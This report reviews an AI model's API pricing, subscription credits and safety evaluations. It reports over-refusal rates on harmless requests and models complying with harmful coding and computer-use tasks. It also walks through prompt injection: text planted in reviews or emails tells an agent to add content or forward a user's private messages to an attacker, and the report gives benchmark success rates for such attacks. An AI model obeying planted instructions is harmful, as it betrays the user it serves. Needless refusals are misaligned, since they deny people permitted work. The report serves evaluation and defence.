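| Model | Normal input | Write, 5 minutes | Write, 1 hour | Read |
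|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts over 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.625 | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.00 | $0.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $16.00 | $0.20 |

Caching text for five minutes saves money the first time a request reuses it. On Haiku 5.5 at the lower prices, a write and a read together cost $0.135 per million tokens, while processing the same text twice costs $0.20. Caching for an hour saves money only from the second read, because a write and one read cost $0.21.

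If the shop gets a question only every ten minutes, five-minute storage costs more than no caching. The stored manual expires before the next question arrives, so the shop pays the write price every time. One-hour storage would solve this.

The batch discount also applies to cached text. In a batch, a cache read on Haiku 5.5 costs half a cent per million tokens for short prompts.

Haiku 5.5's cache prices are a tenth of Haiku 4.5's for short prompts and half for long ones. As with batches, customers who switch from Haiku 4.5 save the same percentage whether they use caching equally on both models or not at all.

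### The price cut on Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic lowered the price of Sonnet 5.5's cache reads from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens nine days after the model went on sale. Riley and Rijo both reported the cut on launch day. The prices for normal input, cache writes and output stayed the same.

Reading cached text used to cost $0.20 on both Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, even though Opus cost twice as much for everything else. This was because an earlier Anthropic price list set cache reads at a tenth of the input price on most models but a twentieth on Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5's reads now also cost a twentieth of its input price, so it is half the price of Opus on every kind of token. Reads on the older Sonnet 5, which has the same input and output prices as Sonnet 5.5, still cost $0.20.

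The cut matters most for agents because they resend the whole history at each step. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 20,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 more, 1,000 written by the model and 1,000 returned by a tool. The first step writes 20,000 tokens to the cache. The second step sends 22,000 tokens, reading 20,000 from the cache and writing 2,000 to it. The fortieth step sends 98,000 tokens and reads 96,000 of them from the cache.

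For a task of *n* steps, the total number of tokens read is

20,000 × (*n* − 1) + 1,000 × (*n* − 1) × (*n* − 2)

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps and exceeds the first once the task is longer than about 22 steps. In a 40-step task, the agent reads its opening instructions 39 times, and the two parts come to 780,000 and 1,482,000 tokens, or about 2.26 million in total.

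This is what the 40-step task costs on Sonnet 5.5, with five-minute storage and no long pauses:

| Item | Tokens | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 98,000 | $0.245 | $0.245 |
| Cache reads | 2,262,000 | $0.452 | $0.226 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.400 | $0.400 |
| Total | | $1.097 | $0.871 |

The saving is 21%. Caching itself saves far more, since the same task would cost $5.12 if the agent's whole history were billed at the normal input price at every step.

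Anthropic put the saving from the cut at around 20%. Halving the read price saves that much if reads were about 40% of the bill. They were 41% in the 40-step task, so Anthropic's figure is plausible for agents that work through a few dozen steps, but customers with other kinds of work can't assume the same saving.

### How the saving varies

The number of steps makes a large difference. For the same agent, the costs are:

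| Steps | Tokens read from the cache | Before the cut | After the cut | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252,000 | $0.25 | $0.22 | 10% |
| 20 | 722,000 | $0.49 | $0.42 | 15% |
| 40 | 2,262,000 | $1.10 | $0.87 | 21% |
| 80 | 7,742,000 | $2.79 | $2.02 | 28% |

Doubling the task from 40 to 80 steps more than triples the reads but only doubles the output. The saving can't reach 50% however long the task is, because writes and output are always part of the bill.

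The saving also depends on whether the history comes from the model or from its tools. Two agents that each add 6,000 tokens per step for 40 steps read the same amount from the cache. If 5,000 of each step's tokens are tool results, such as files or search results, the cut saves 25%. If the model writes 5,000 of them itself, perhaps because it reasons at length, the cut saves only 14%, because more of the bill is for output.

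Some tasks gain almost nothing:

- A single request with no reused text saves nothing.
- A 5,000-token report based on a stored 10,000-token style guide saves 2%, since nearly all of its cost is output.
- An agent that waits more than five minutes between steps keeps losing its cache.

A single long pause can cancel almost two thirds of what the price cut saves on the 40-step task. If the agent waits for a person's approval about halfway through and its cache expires, it has to write 60,000 tokens again for 15 cents instead of reading them for 0.6 cents, a difference of 14.4 cents. One-hour storage throughout would add 14.7 cents, so it is worth paying for if the agent is likely to pause more than once for long enough to lose its cache.

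The lower price of cache reads can save more on short questions about a long document than on agents. The question about a stored 150,000-token document in the earlier example now costs 2.5 cents on Sonnet instead of about 4, a saving of 37.5%. A legal team that asks dozens of questions about one contract would benefit, as long as the questions come close enough together to keep the contract in the cache.

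Cheaper reads also reduce the savings from compacting an agent's history. Suppose the agent replaces its first 20 steps with a 2,000-token summary and keeps its opening prompt in the cache. After subtracting the cost of the summary, this would have saved about 11.5 cents on the 40-step task at the old price, but it now saves 4.5 cents. A developer may reasonably prefer to pay the 4.5 cents and keep the full history rather than risk the summary leaving something out.

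### Haiku and Sonnet after the cut

The same 40-step task costs about 5.5 cents on Haiku 5.5. Sonnet's cost has fallen from 20 times that to 16 times, because its cache reads are now only ten times the price of Haiku's. The gap is still wide enough that the cut is unlikely to change anyone's choice of model for a task of this length.

Haiku's price advantage over Sonnet shrinks once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The agent's 41st prompt is exactly 100,000 tokens long, so Haiku's lower prices still apply and the step costs 0.17 cents. The 42nd prompt passes the limit, and the step costs 0.88 cents, compared with 2.5 cents on Sonnet. From then on, a step on Haiku costs about a third as much as on Sonnet, so a developer who expects Haiku to need many more steps or retries would save little by choosing it. Compaction just before the limit still makes sense on Haiku.

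When the text is already cached for both models, the question about the 150,000-token document costs 1 cent on Haiku, 1.5 cents less than on Sonnet. Before the cut to Sonnet's cache-read price, the difference was 3 cents.

### Who gets the API credits

Since October, some Claude subscriptions have included a monthly sum to spend on the API, which subscribers otherwise pay for separately. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* gives these amounts:

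| Plan at launch | Monthly API credit |
|---|---|
| Max 5x | $100 |
| Max 20x | $200 |
| Team, Standard seat | $20 per seat |
| Team, Premium seat | $100 per seat |

A Team plan's credits go into one shared balance of at most $500 a month. Anthropic's example is a team with three Standard and two Premium seats, which gets $260. Five Premium seats or 25 Standard seats reach the cap, so a team with 50 Standard seats gets an average of $10 per seat. Discounted Team plans for nonprofits and scientists get the same credits. Free, Pro and Enterprise plans get none.

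On October 30, Anthropic renamed Max 5x to Max and Max 20x to Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* reported that the plans still cost $100 and $200 a month. The monthly API credits are also unchanged, at $100 for Max, $200 for Ultra and up to $500 for Team, according to Anthropic's current plan table.

For the two individual plans, the credit equals the subscription price, so a subscriber who would have spent that much on the API anyway in effect gets the subscription free. The $100 credit pays for about 114 of the 40-step tasks on Sonnet 5.5 (it would have paid for 91 before the price cut) or about 1,800 on Haiku 5.5.

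### Claiming and spending them

Subscribers have to claim the credits on the billing page in Claude's settings, using a web browser even if they subscribed on a phone. They also have to link their plan to an organisation in the Claude Console, the website where developers manage API accounts. Anyone without one can create it at that point, and no payment card is needed. New subscribers have to wait seven days before they can claim.

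On a Team plan, only an owner can do this, and they also need an owner, admin or billing role in the Console organisation. Each plan can fund only one organisation, and subscribers have to contact Anthropic support to change which one.

The credits work with every Claude model available on Anthropic's own platform, including in batches and in its hosted service for running agents. They do not cover:

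- interactive use of Claude Code
- extra use of the Claude apps after a subscriber reaches the plan's limits
- Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
- third-party apps that bill Claude use through a linked account, an exclusion that appears in Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*

The monthly API credits are easy to confuse with "usage credits", which subscribers can buy to keep working in the apps after they reach a limit. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that the two are separate and that the monthly API credits can't pay for this extra use.

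Unused monthly API credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. A developer on the $100 plan who uses nothing in October and $180 worth in November loses the October credit and has to pay $80 in November. Credits that customers buy last for a year. The API uses the monthly credits first, which benefits the customer because those credits expire sooner.

According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, subscribers who upgrade from Max to Ultra partway through a month get part of the larger credit immediately if they have already claimed their monthly credit. They get the full $200 with the next billing cycle.

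### When the credits run out

The next step depends on how the Console organisation pays. If it has bought credits, API usage then draws on those. If it has turned on *auto-reload*, Anthropic charges its card for more credits whenever the balance falls to a level the organisation has set. With a trigger of $10 and a target balance of $50, each purchase would be $40. An organisation that pays by monthly invoice gets a bill for the excess.

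If the organisation has no other credits and auto-reload is off, its API requests fail until the next monthly credit arrives. Anthropic does not add the excess to the subscription bill. This suits someone experimenting who wants a firm spending limit. It is risky for a live service such as a shop's support assistant, especially since everyone with an API key in the organisation shares the balance. One colleague's test script could use up the month's credit and take the assistant offline.

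Willison welcomed the option to turn off auto-reload. Four days earlier, he had argued in another post that almost every service would need hard spending caps by default.

### How the offer compares with OpenAI's

Willison called the credits "really generous" and wrote that they make it much easier for subscribers to use the API. But he thought heavy API users still got a better deal from OpenAI, which let people use a subscription to Codex, its coding tool, for their own API work. Anthropic's credit is a fixed sum spent at list prices, while a subscription's usage allowance can be worth far more than the subscription costs.

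Two days before the credits were announced, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) published tests of how much use each company's plans allow, in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*. Their main result favours Anthropic, but it concerns use within the plans, not API credits. They also link to a June estimate that a subscriber on a $200 Claude plan can use $8,000 worth of tokens, 40 times the API credit that now comes with the plan. If an OpenAI plan at the same price allowed only a fifth as much, its allowance would still be worth $1,600. This calculation is rough because the limits may have changed between June and October, but it supports Willison's view of heavy API use.

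Anthropic's subscribers can also run some of their own programs within their plan's usage limits. The Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and the command that runs Claude Code from a script both draw on those limits when the user signs in with a Claude plan. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* explains that the API credits pay for this work only if the user runs it with an API key from the linked organisation. Subscribers who build personal tools with the SDK may therefore do better to sign in with their plan and save the credits for direct API calls. Anthropic announced changes to this arrangement earlier in the year but paused them in June, so it may not be permanent.

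OpenAI introduced its own monthly API credits on October 29. KIberblick's *OpenAI zieht nach* (2026) reported that subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $100, $200 or $500 a month, get a credit equal to the price of their plan. It quoted Willison, who called the offer "pretty much exactly the same deal". OpenAI also doubled the Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 plans. Anthropic's credit had therefore been an advantage over OpenAI for about three weeks. Developers choosing between the two subscriptions now have more reason to compare their usage allowances and the rules on using them outside the apps.

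## Harmful requests and hidden instructions

People can misuse a model like Haiku 5.5 in two ways. A user can ask for something harmful, such as malware or false information about how to vote, and the model should refuse. Or an outsider can plant instructions in material the model reads while doing an ordinary task, and the model should ignore them and keep helping the user. Anthropic (2026) tested Haiku 5.5 for both kinds of misuse and summarised the results in its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety work.

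Anthropic ran most of these tests without the extra protections it adds to its products. Pogorelec names two of them, monitoring and real-time *probes* (small programs that check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble while it works). People who use the products may therefore get fewer harmful answers than the tests suggest, but also more refusals, because such protections sometimes block legitimate work.

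### Harmful and harmless messages

The conversation tests cover weapons, extremism, tracking and surveillance, child safety, mental health and elections. Some use a single message, either a harmful request or a harmless question about a sensitive subject. In others, a simulated user moves gradually towards a harmful outcome over a longer conversation. The tests include harmless questions because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

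Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 responded safely to 99.71% of the harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.82% of the harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 wrongly refused 3.05% of the harmless requests.

In this test, Haiku 5.5 received a nearly final version of the Claude.ai *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. When Anthropic tested the larger Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. If they also help Haiku, it would score below 99.71% without them.

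Developers who use the API write their own system prompt or send none. They can borrow from the Claude.ai prompt, which Anthropic publishes in its documentation. At Haiku's lower price, 1,000 tokens of safety instructions add $100 to the cost of a million requests, before caching. That is cheap for a public chat service. But sorting a million short emails costs about $42 without reasoning, so the instructions would more than triple that bill. They are also less useful for sorting, because a model that can only return a label can write little that is harmful.

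### Elections

Anthropic's election test has 600 single messages based on patterns in real use. Half are harmful, such as requests for content that would intimidate people into not voting, and half are legitimate. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful messages, both on Claude.ai and through the API with no system prompt. It refused 0.33% of the legitimate messages, or one in 300. Haiku 4.5 refused none, but Anthropic says that difference is within the margin of error.

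A perfect score on 300 messages is good evidence against a high failure rate but weak evidence against a low one. A model that failed on 1% of such messages would have only a 5% chance of getting all 300 right, while one that failed on 0.1% would get them all right about three times in four.

For the longer conversations, another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. Anthropic's policy experts wrote its instructions. These are the shares of conversations in which each Haiku responded appropriately from beginning to end:

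| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 98% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |

Haiku 5.5 had the highest scores of any recent model Anthropic tested. Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse on Claude.ai than through the API, and Haiku 5.5 did no better there, so the Claude.ai system prompt doesn't make a model safer on every subject.

The test measures whether Haiku answers legitimate questions and refuses harmful ones, not whether its answers are correct. Haiku's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so a voter who asks about a later change to polling places could get an outdated answer.

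### Weapons, self-harm and eating disorders

Haiku 5.5 also improved in long conversations about surveillance and about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It got worse on weapons, at least through the API without a system prompt. By contrast, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations, according to its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests. An overall score can hide changes like these, so developers should check the results for the subjects their users are likely to bring up.

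The decline on weapons mainly affects developers who send requests without a system prompt. Anthropic also runs separate filters for chemical and biological weapons on the released model.

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic also found remaining weaknesses in sensitive conversations, including those about self-harm and eating disorders. These subjects are hard for any model because a message often doesn't show whether the person is at risk. Someone who asks how many calories to eat per day may be training for a race or may have an eating disorder.

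Even a larger model sometimes responds unsafely to messages that could reinforce disordered eating, such as requests for a calorie target below a safe level. In Anthropic's tests through the API, Opus 5.5, which is much more capable than Haiku, responded safely to 95.64% of single messages of this kind, slightly below Opus 5's 96.89%. It refused none of the harmless questions about nutrition, recovery and body image. Haiku's rate of safe responses may be better or worse, but a developer shouldn't assume that 99.71% applies to this subject.

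Anthropic advises API developers to add their own safeguards. A health app, for example, might pass any conversation that mentions self-harm to a trained person. A separate Haiku request could check each message for such mentions. At 500 tokens each, checking a million messages would cost about $50 for input, plus a little for the one-word answers. Haiku might miss some of the same signs in this check as it does in conversation, so the developer would have to test the check too.

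### Harmful jobs for agents

An agent can carry out a harmful task, not just describe one. Anthropic tested this with Haiku working as a coding agent in Claude Code and operating a computer.

The coding test has 61 requests that break Anthropic's usage policy, including requests for malware and for software that monitors people without their consent. Another 61 requests are sensitive but permitted, such as requests to check a website for weaknesses or analyse the results of a security test. Anthropic ran each request 10 times, for 610 attempts in each set.

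In the computer test, the model had control of a computer in a closed-off environment and received 112 harmful tasks. They covered three areas: surveillance and unauthorised collection of personal data, harmful content, and abuse at scale. These are the shares that each model refused:

| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
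| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 also assisted with 98.9% of the permitted coding requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. Making a model more cautious can raise its refusal rate on harmful requests, but it would then refuse more permitted ones too. Haiku 5.5 refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the permitted ones than Haiku 4.5 did, so it has become better at distinguishing them. The 112 computer tasks are all harmful, so that test can't show whether the higher refusal rate came with more caution about legitimate tasks.

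Opus 5.5 shows the trade-off. In Anthropic's comparison for its launch, it helped with permitted security work more often than any other model and refused malicious requests least often.

The differences between the 5.5 models are small. Sonnet 5.5 refused about six more of the 610 harmful coding attempts than Haiku did, and Haiku led Sonnet and Opus by three or four of the 112 tasks on the computer test. A different selection of tasks could easily reverse either ranking, but Haiku's gains of 18 and 24 points over Haiku 4.5 are far too large to be explained by task selection.

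Haiku 5.5 still complied with about 96 of the 610 harmful coding attempts and nearly a fifth of the computer tasks. These results aren't comparable with the 99.71% in conversation. People may use the same security program for attack or defence, so many coding requests are harder to judge than an open request for help with violence. Haiku also had the Claude.ai system prompt in the conversation test, and a conversation can end safely without a refusal, for instance if the model offers harmless advice instead.

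A refusal rate doesn't show how much damage the accepted requests could do. Malware written by Haiku may not work, since Haiku is far worse at hacking than Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters block penetration testing (trial attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), so security teams will get less help from the released product than the 98.9% figure suggests.

### How prompt injection works

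*Prompt injection* is an attempt to control a model through the material it reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise 20 hotel reviews, and one review tells any AI model to finish with a joke about penguins. The user may never read that review. A model that resists prompt injection summarises the reviews without adding the joke. If the model does add it, the reviewer has controlled part of the answer.

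The difficulty is that the model receives the user's request and the reviews as ordinary text in one prompt. The API marks which parts came from the user and which from a tool, but the model still has to learn to treat text from a tool as information only. It can't ignore every instruction in that text, because users often want it to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a recipe or a manual.

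A joke does no harm, but an agent may be able to read private files or send messages. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells Claude to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. Here the user has done nothing wrong, so training the model to refuse harmful users would not help much. Forwarding messages is a normal task for an email agent, and it is harmful here because the instruction came from the attacker instead of the user.

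### Results on the Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a company that works on AI security, created the first of Anthropic's two tests together with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The test measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. With 15 attempts, the results are:

| Model and type of work | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
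|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, overall | 83.2% |
| Haiku 5.5, overall | 7.1% |
| Haiku 5.5, coding | 0.2% |
| Haiku 5.5, tool use | 4.0% |
| Haiku 5.5, computer use through the screen | 24.4% |
| Opus 5.5, overall | 1.0% |

Haiku 5.5's overall rate of 7.1% is a twelfth of Haiku 4.5's, but it averages very different kinds of work. The three separate results imply that computer use makes up about 15% to 29% of the benchmark. The computer-use rate of 24.4% is the better figure for planning if a customer's agents work through the screen. A customer who uses Haiku only for coding can expect a rate much lower than 7.1%.

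Computer use may be harder to protect because a screenshot combines the user's own windows, a program's buttons and a stranger's text in one picture, where only position and appearance distinguish them. This matters particularly for Haiku because Anthropic recommends it for browser work.

The chance of success on a single attempt is lower than on 15. If *p* is that chance and each attempt is independent of the others, then

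chance within 15 attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^15

This gives a *p* of about 0.5% for Haiku 5.5's overall result, compared with 11% for Haiku 4.5. It is about 1.8% for computer use, and less than 0.1% for Opus 5.5.

But attempts are probably not independent, because some situations may be easy to exploit and others almost impossible. In the extreme case, attacks would succeed on the first attempt in 7.1% of situations and never in the rest, so the success rate for a single attempt would also be 7.1%. The true average success rate per attempt for Haiku 5.5 must therefore lie between 0.5% and 7.1%, and for computer use between 1.8% and 24.4%.

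Anthropic ran its own models on this benchmark without its extra protections against prompt injection. Three models from other companies, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were not tested on computer use, where Haiku was weakest. Comparing their overall results directly with Haiku's 7.1% would therefore be unfair to Haiku.

### An attacker trained on earlier Claude models

The second test uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a program that had been able to practise on earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran it 200 times in each of 54 coding and computer scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5, about the same rate as against Anthropic's most advanced models. Against Haiku 4.5, 58% of attempts succeeded in the coding scenarios and 19% in the computer scenarios.

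A success rate of one in 1,000 would mean about ten successes in the whole test. If all ten came from the same scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in 5% of the attempts at that scenario and never in any other. A company whose agents do that kind of work would be much less safe than the average suggests.

Pogorelec notes that Anthropic reported this test both with and without its prompt-injection probes. The figures here are from the test without the probes, so the low success rate does not depend on them.

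The results of the two computer-use tests differ widely, at 24.4% on the benchmark and under 0.1% against the trained attacker, partly because the tests count attempts differently. The benchmark gives the attacker 15 chances, while the second test counts every attempt separately. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts is 1.5%.

A large gap remains even on the most favourable reading of the benchmark, where about 1.8% of attack attempts in computer use succeeded, at least 18 times the rate in the other test. The tasks and attacks in the two tests must therefore differ in ways that affect the success rate. The trained attacker learned from older models, so it may be very good at exploiting weaknesses that Haiku 5.5 no longer has and may miss any new ones. The benchmark has to work on models from several companies, so its attacks can't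 depend on behaviour specific to one of them.

In both tests, Haiku 5.5 was hard to attack when coding. For computer use, it is safer to plan around the benchmark figure, because a real attacker can use whichever kind of attack works best.

### Small failure rates at high volume

At the volumes Haiku is meant for, even a low failure rate produces a steady number of failures. Suppose a public chat service handles ten million messages a month. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and one in 50 is harmless but sensitive, the test results would translate into these monthly totals:

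- 29 unsafe responses to 10,000 harmful messages
- 1,640 wrong refusals of 200,000 sensitive but harmless messages, compared with 6,100 on Haiku 4.5

Wrong refusals would be far more common than unsafe responses, though one unsafe response can do much more damage. The two proportions are guesses, and they would differ between, for example, a service for teenagers and a shop. The calculation also assumes that the service uses a system prompt as effective as Claude.ai's.

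The risk from prompt injection depends on how many attempts the agents encounter, which may have little to do with how many requests they handle. An agent that reads only a company's own invoices may never encounter one. Suppose a company's computer-use agents encounter 1,000 attempts in a year. At the highest success rate consistent with the trained-attacker test, one attempt would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success would be 63%. At 1.8%, the lowest rate consistent with the benchmark, about 18 would succeed.

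The harm a successful attack can cause depends on what the agent is able to do. An agent that can only return one of three labels can at worst return the wrong one, but an agent that can send email or make payments can do lasting damage. It makes sense to require a person's approval for those steps, even though waiting slows the work. A Haiku subagent that reads web pages for Opus should have only the access it needs to read them. Opus also has to treat the subagent's report with some caution, because a successful attack on Haiku could affect the report.

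A company could instead have Opus 5.5 read the outside material. For a million web pages of 2,500 tokens each, input costs $250 on Haiku and $10,000 on Opus. If 1,000 of those pages contained a prompt injection attempt, and each attempt succeeded independently at the benchmark's overall rate for the model, about five would succeed against Haiku and fewer than one against Opus. The company would pay roughly $2,300 for each attack it prevented. If the same situations always failed, as in the extreme case above, 71 would succeed against Haiku and 10 against Opus, and preventing each one would cost about $160.

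## Risk assessment and the safeguards it was released with

Refusal and prompt injection tests cover everyday misuse. Before releasing a model, Anthropic also assesses whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. It does this under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases a model's safeguards on its dangerous capabilities.

### From tests to a release decision

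Anthropic starts with a threat, a particular way a model could cause catastrophic harm. For several threats, it has set a threshold, an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. It tests the new model, compares it with models it has already assessed, and decides whether to treat the threshold as met. That decision determines the safeguards, and Anthropic then judges the remaining risk. A risk report from the time of Claude Opus 4.6 followed much the same order. For automated AI research, it described the threat and the models concerned, then their abilities and use, then the protections, and finally gave an overall assessment.

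For Haiku 5.5, the process led to four conclusions:

| Risk | Threshold or rating | Conclusion | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | CB-1: significant help to someone with a basic technical background | Treated as met | Automated tests |
| New chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: significant help with making them | Not met | Comparison with stronger models |
| Automated AI research | Doing the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speeding it up | Not met | Comparison with Opus 5.5 |
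| Behaviour Anthropic did not intend | Overall rating of catastrophic risk | Low | Separate assessment |

"Treated as met" means that, as a precaution, Anthropic protects Haiku 5.5 as if it could help someone make a weapon, although Anthropic has not established that it could.

### The argument from stronger models

Anthropic argues that Haiku 5.5 must be below two of the thresholds because Opus 5.5, a more capable model, is below them. Haiku 5.5 is also less capable than the older Opus 5 on most of Anthropic's tests.

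The argument about new weapons also depends on an earlier assessment. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos. If Anthropic misjudged how much those weaknesses matter, the mistake would also affect its assessments of Opus 5.5 and, in turn, Haiku.

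The reasoning is strongest where a threshold requires many abilities at once, as the one for AI research does. A model that replaced a research team would have to plan experiments, write and repair code, and judge results over long periods. A much weaker model can't make up for all of that with one unusual strength. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that even Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and its internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development. Opus 5.5 scored 169.12 on the company's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, and Haiku 5.5 scored well below that.

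A model can be weaker than another on most tests and still be stronger at a narrow, dangerous skill, so Anthropic also needs tests in each dangerous field.

Price also complicates the comparison. For short prompts, Haiku costs a fortieth as much per token as Opus 5.5, so a user could make 40 attempts with Haiku for the price of one with Opus. If Opus succeeded at a task half the time and Haiku 2% of the time, 40 independent attempts with Haiku would produce at least one success 55% of the time, slightly better than a single attempt with Opus.

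Those extra attempts help only someone who can recognise a success. It is easy to tell whether a program runs or crashes, but much harder to judge a research plan in biology, where picking the one good answer out of 40 may take expertise the user lacks. The comparison with stronger models is therefore more convincing for new biological weapons than it would be for hacking.

### Chemical and biological weapons

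Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 four automated tests related to CB-1. The model scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, but lower than Opus 5. Anthropic had already released both models with the protections that Haiku 5.5 now has, so it had no reason, based on these scores, to choose weaker ones.

Anthropic also runs tests with human experts and participants on its most capable models, but it left these out for Haiku 5.5 because the model is not at the frontier. Automated tests are easy to repeat and compare across models, but they can't measure how much further a person would get with the model than with textbooks and a search engine.

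The missing human tests matter little for CB-1. Anthropic assumed that Haiku meets that threshold, so if the automated tests overstate its ability, the only consequence is that it has filters it did not need. A mistake would be more serious for CB-2. If Haiku met that threshold, it would be on sale with safeguards that were too weak, and there would have been no human test of Haiku itself to catch the error.

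Developing new weapons takes rare expertise and judgement. Anthropic estimates that Haiku is more capable in this area than Sonnet 5 and less capable than Opus 5. It rates Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 well above Haiku, and none of those three meets CB-2.

One result did not fit this order. In one part of one test, Haiku 5.5 was better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. But it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, and with longer, open-ended research tasks.

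Designing a sequence with a desired behaviour is usually harder than predicting how a given sequence will behave, because the model has to propose good candidates from an enormous number of possibilities as well as judge them. A scientist who already has good candidates could use accurate predictions, but someone without training would also need the model to come up with the candidates.

Haiku's lead may also be partly luck. If a weaker model has a 5% chance of beating a stronger one on any single part of a test, it has a 64% chance of winning at least one of 20 independent parts. Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 is reasonable on this evidence, mainly because Haiku failed at the later steps. Its lower overall ability alone would not have justified dismissing the RNA result.

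The CB-1 safeguards include automated filters designed to detect and block attempts to get help with weapons. Sonnet 5.5 has the same filters as Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. A biologist may therefore get an answer from Haiku 5.5 that Opus 5.5 would withhold, though Haiku 5.5 is worse at biology.

### A higher standard than for Haiku 4.5

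Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The levels are packages of security measures and limits on use, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 was the standard for models that gave little dangerous help beyond what people could find elsewhere. ASL-3, for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, added filters against weapons requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

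Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Haiku 4.5 that its tests had found only limited risks that the model would help with weapons. The model could therefore be released under a lower safety standard than ASL-3, which applied to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

The CB thresholds have since come to serve part of this purpose, though Anthropic still describes the protections on Opus 5.5 as ASL-3. Haiku 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as larger models released a few months earlier. It is at the lower end of the normal range, whereas the previous generation's small model was an exception.

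Some customers will notice the change. For example, a company that uses Haiku 4.5 to sort pesticide safety documents sends text that a weapons filter could mistake for something dangerous. It would be sensible for such a company to run a sample through Haiku 5.5 before switching and count the blocked requests.

### Cybersecurity results

Anthropic measured Haiku's hacking ability with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Pogorelec reports two results. In a test on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Haiku 5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution in 4 of 410 runs, or about 1%. Arbitrary code execution means being able to run any program on the target. In a test of multi-stage operations, the models completed these shares of the challenges:

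| Model | Challenges completed |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 (pre-release version) | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.6% |

If the 410 runs were independent, the true rate in the browser test could be between about 0.3% and 2.5%. The 3.3% in the other test comes from a version of Haiku that Anthropic may have changed before release. Neither uncertainty is nearly large enough to account for the gap between Haiku and the larger models.

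Sonnet completed 14 times as many of the multi-stage challenges as Haiku, although it scored less than twice as high on Terminal-Bench. As on OSWorld, long chains of steps may explain much of the difference. If each challenge had ten equally hard stages and a model had to pass all of them, the scores would mean that Haiku passes each stage 71% of the time, Sonnet 93% and Opus 96%. Raising Haiku's rate to 80% would more than triple its score, to about 11%. A fairly small improvement in the next Haiku could therefore make it considerably more dangerous.

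Haiku 5.5 is better than Haiku 4.5 at finding weaknesses and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of them). It also beat Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym, another of Anthropic's hacking tests, but was far behind the other 5.5 models.

### What the cybersecurity filters allow

Anthropic set Haiku 5.5's filters between those of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in strictness, in line with the model's abilities. They allow more kinds of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's filters do, but block penetration testing and other techniques that attackers are more likely to use. Qualified security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for looser restrictions.

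Penetration testing is legitimate when the system's owner has agreed to it, but a tester's requests can look the same as a criminal's. A filter works from the text of a request and usually cannot confirm that the owner agreed, so the verification programme checks the customer instead.

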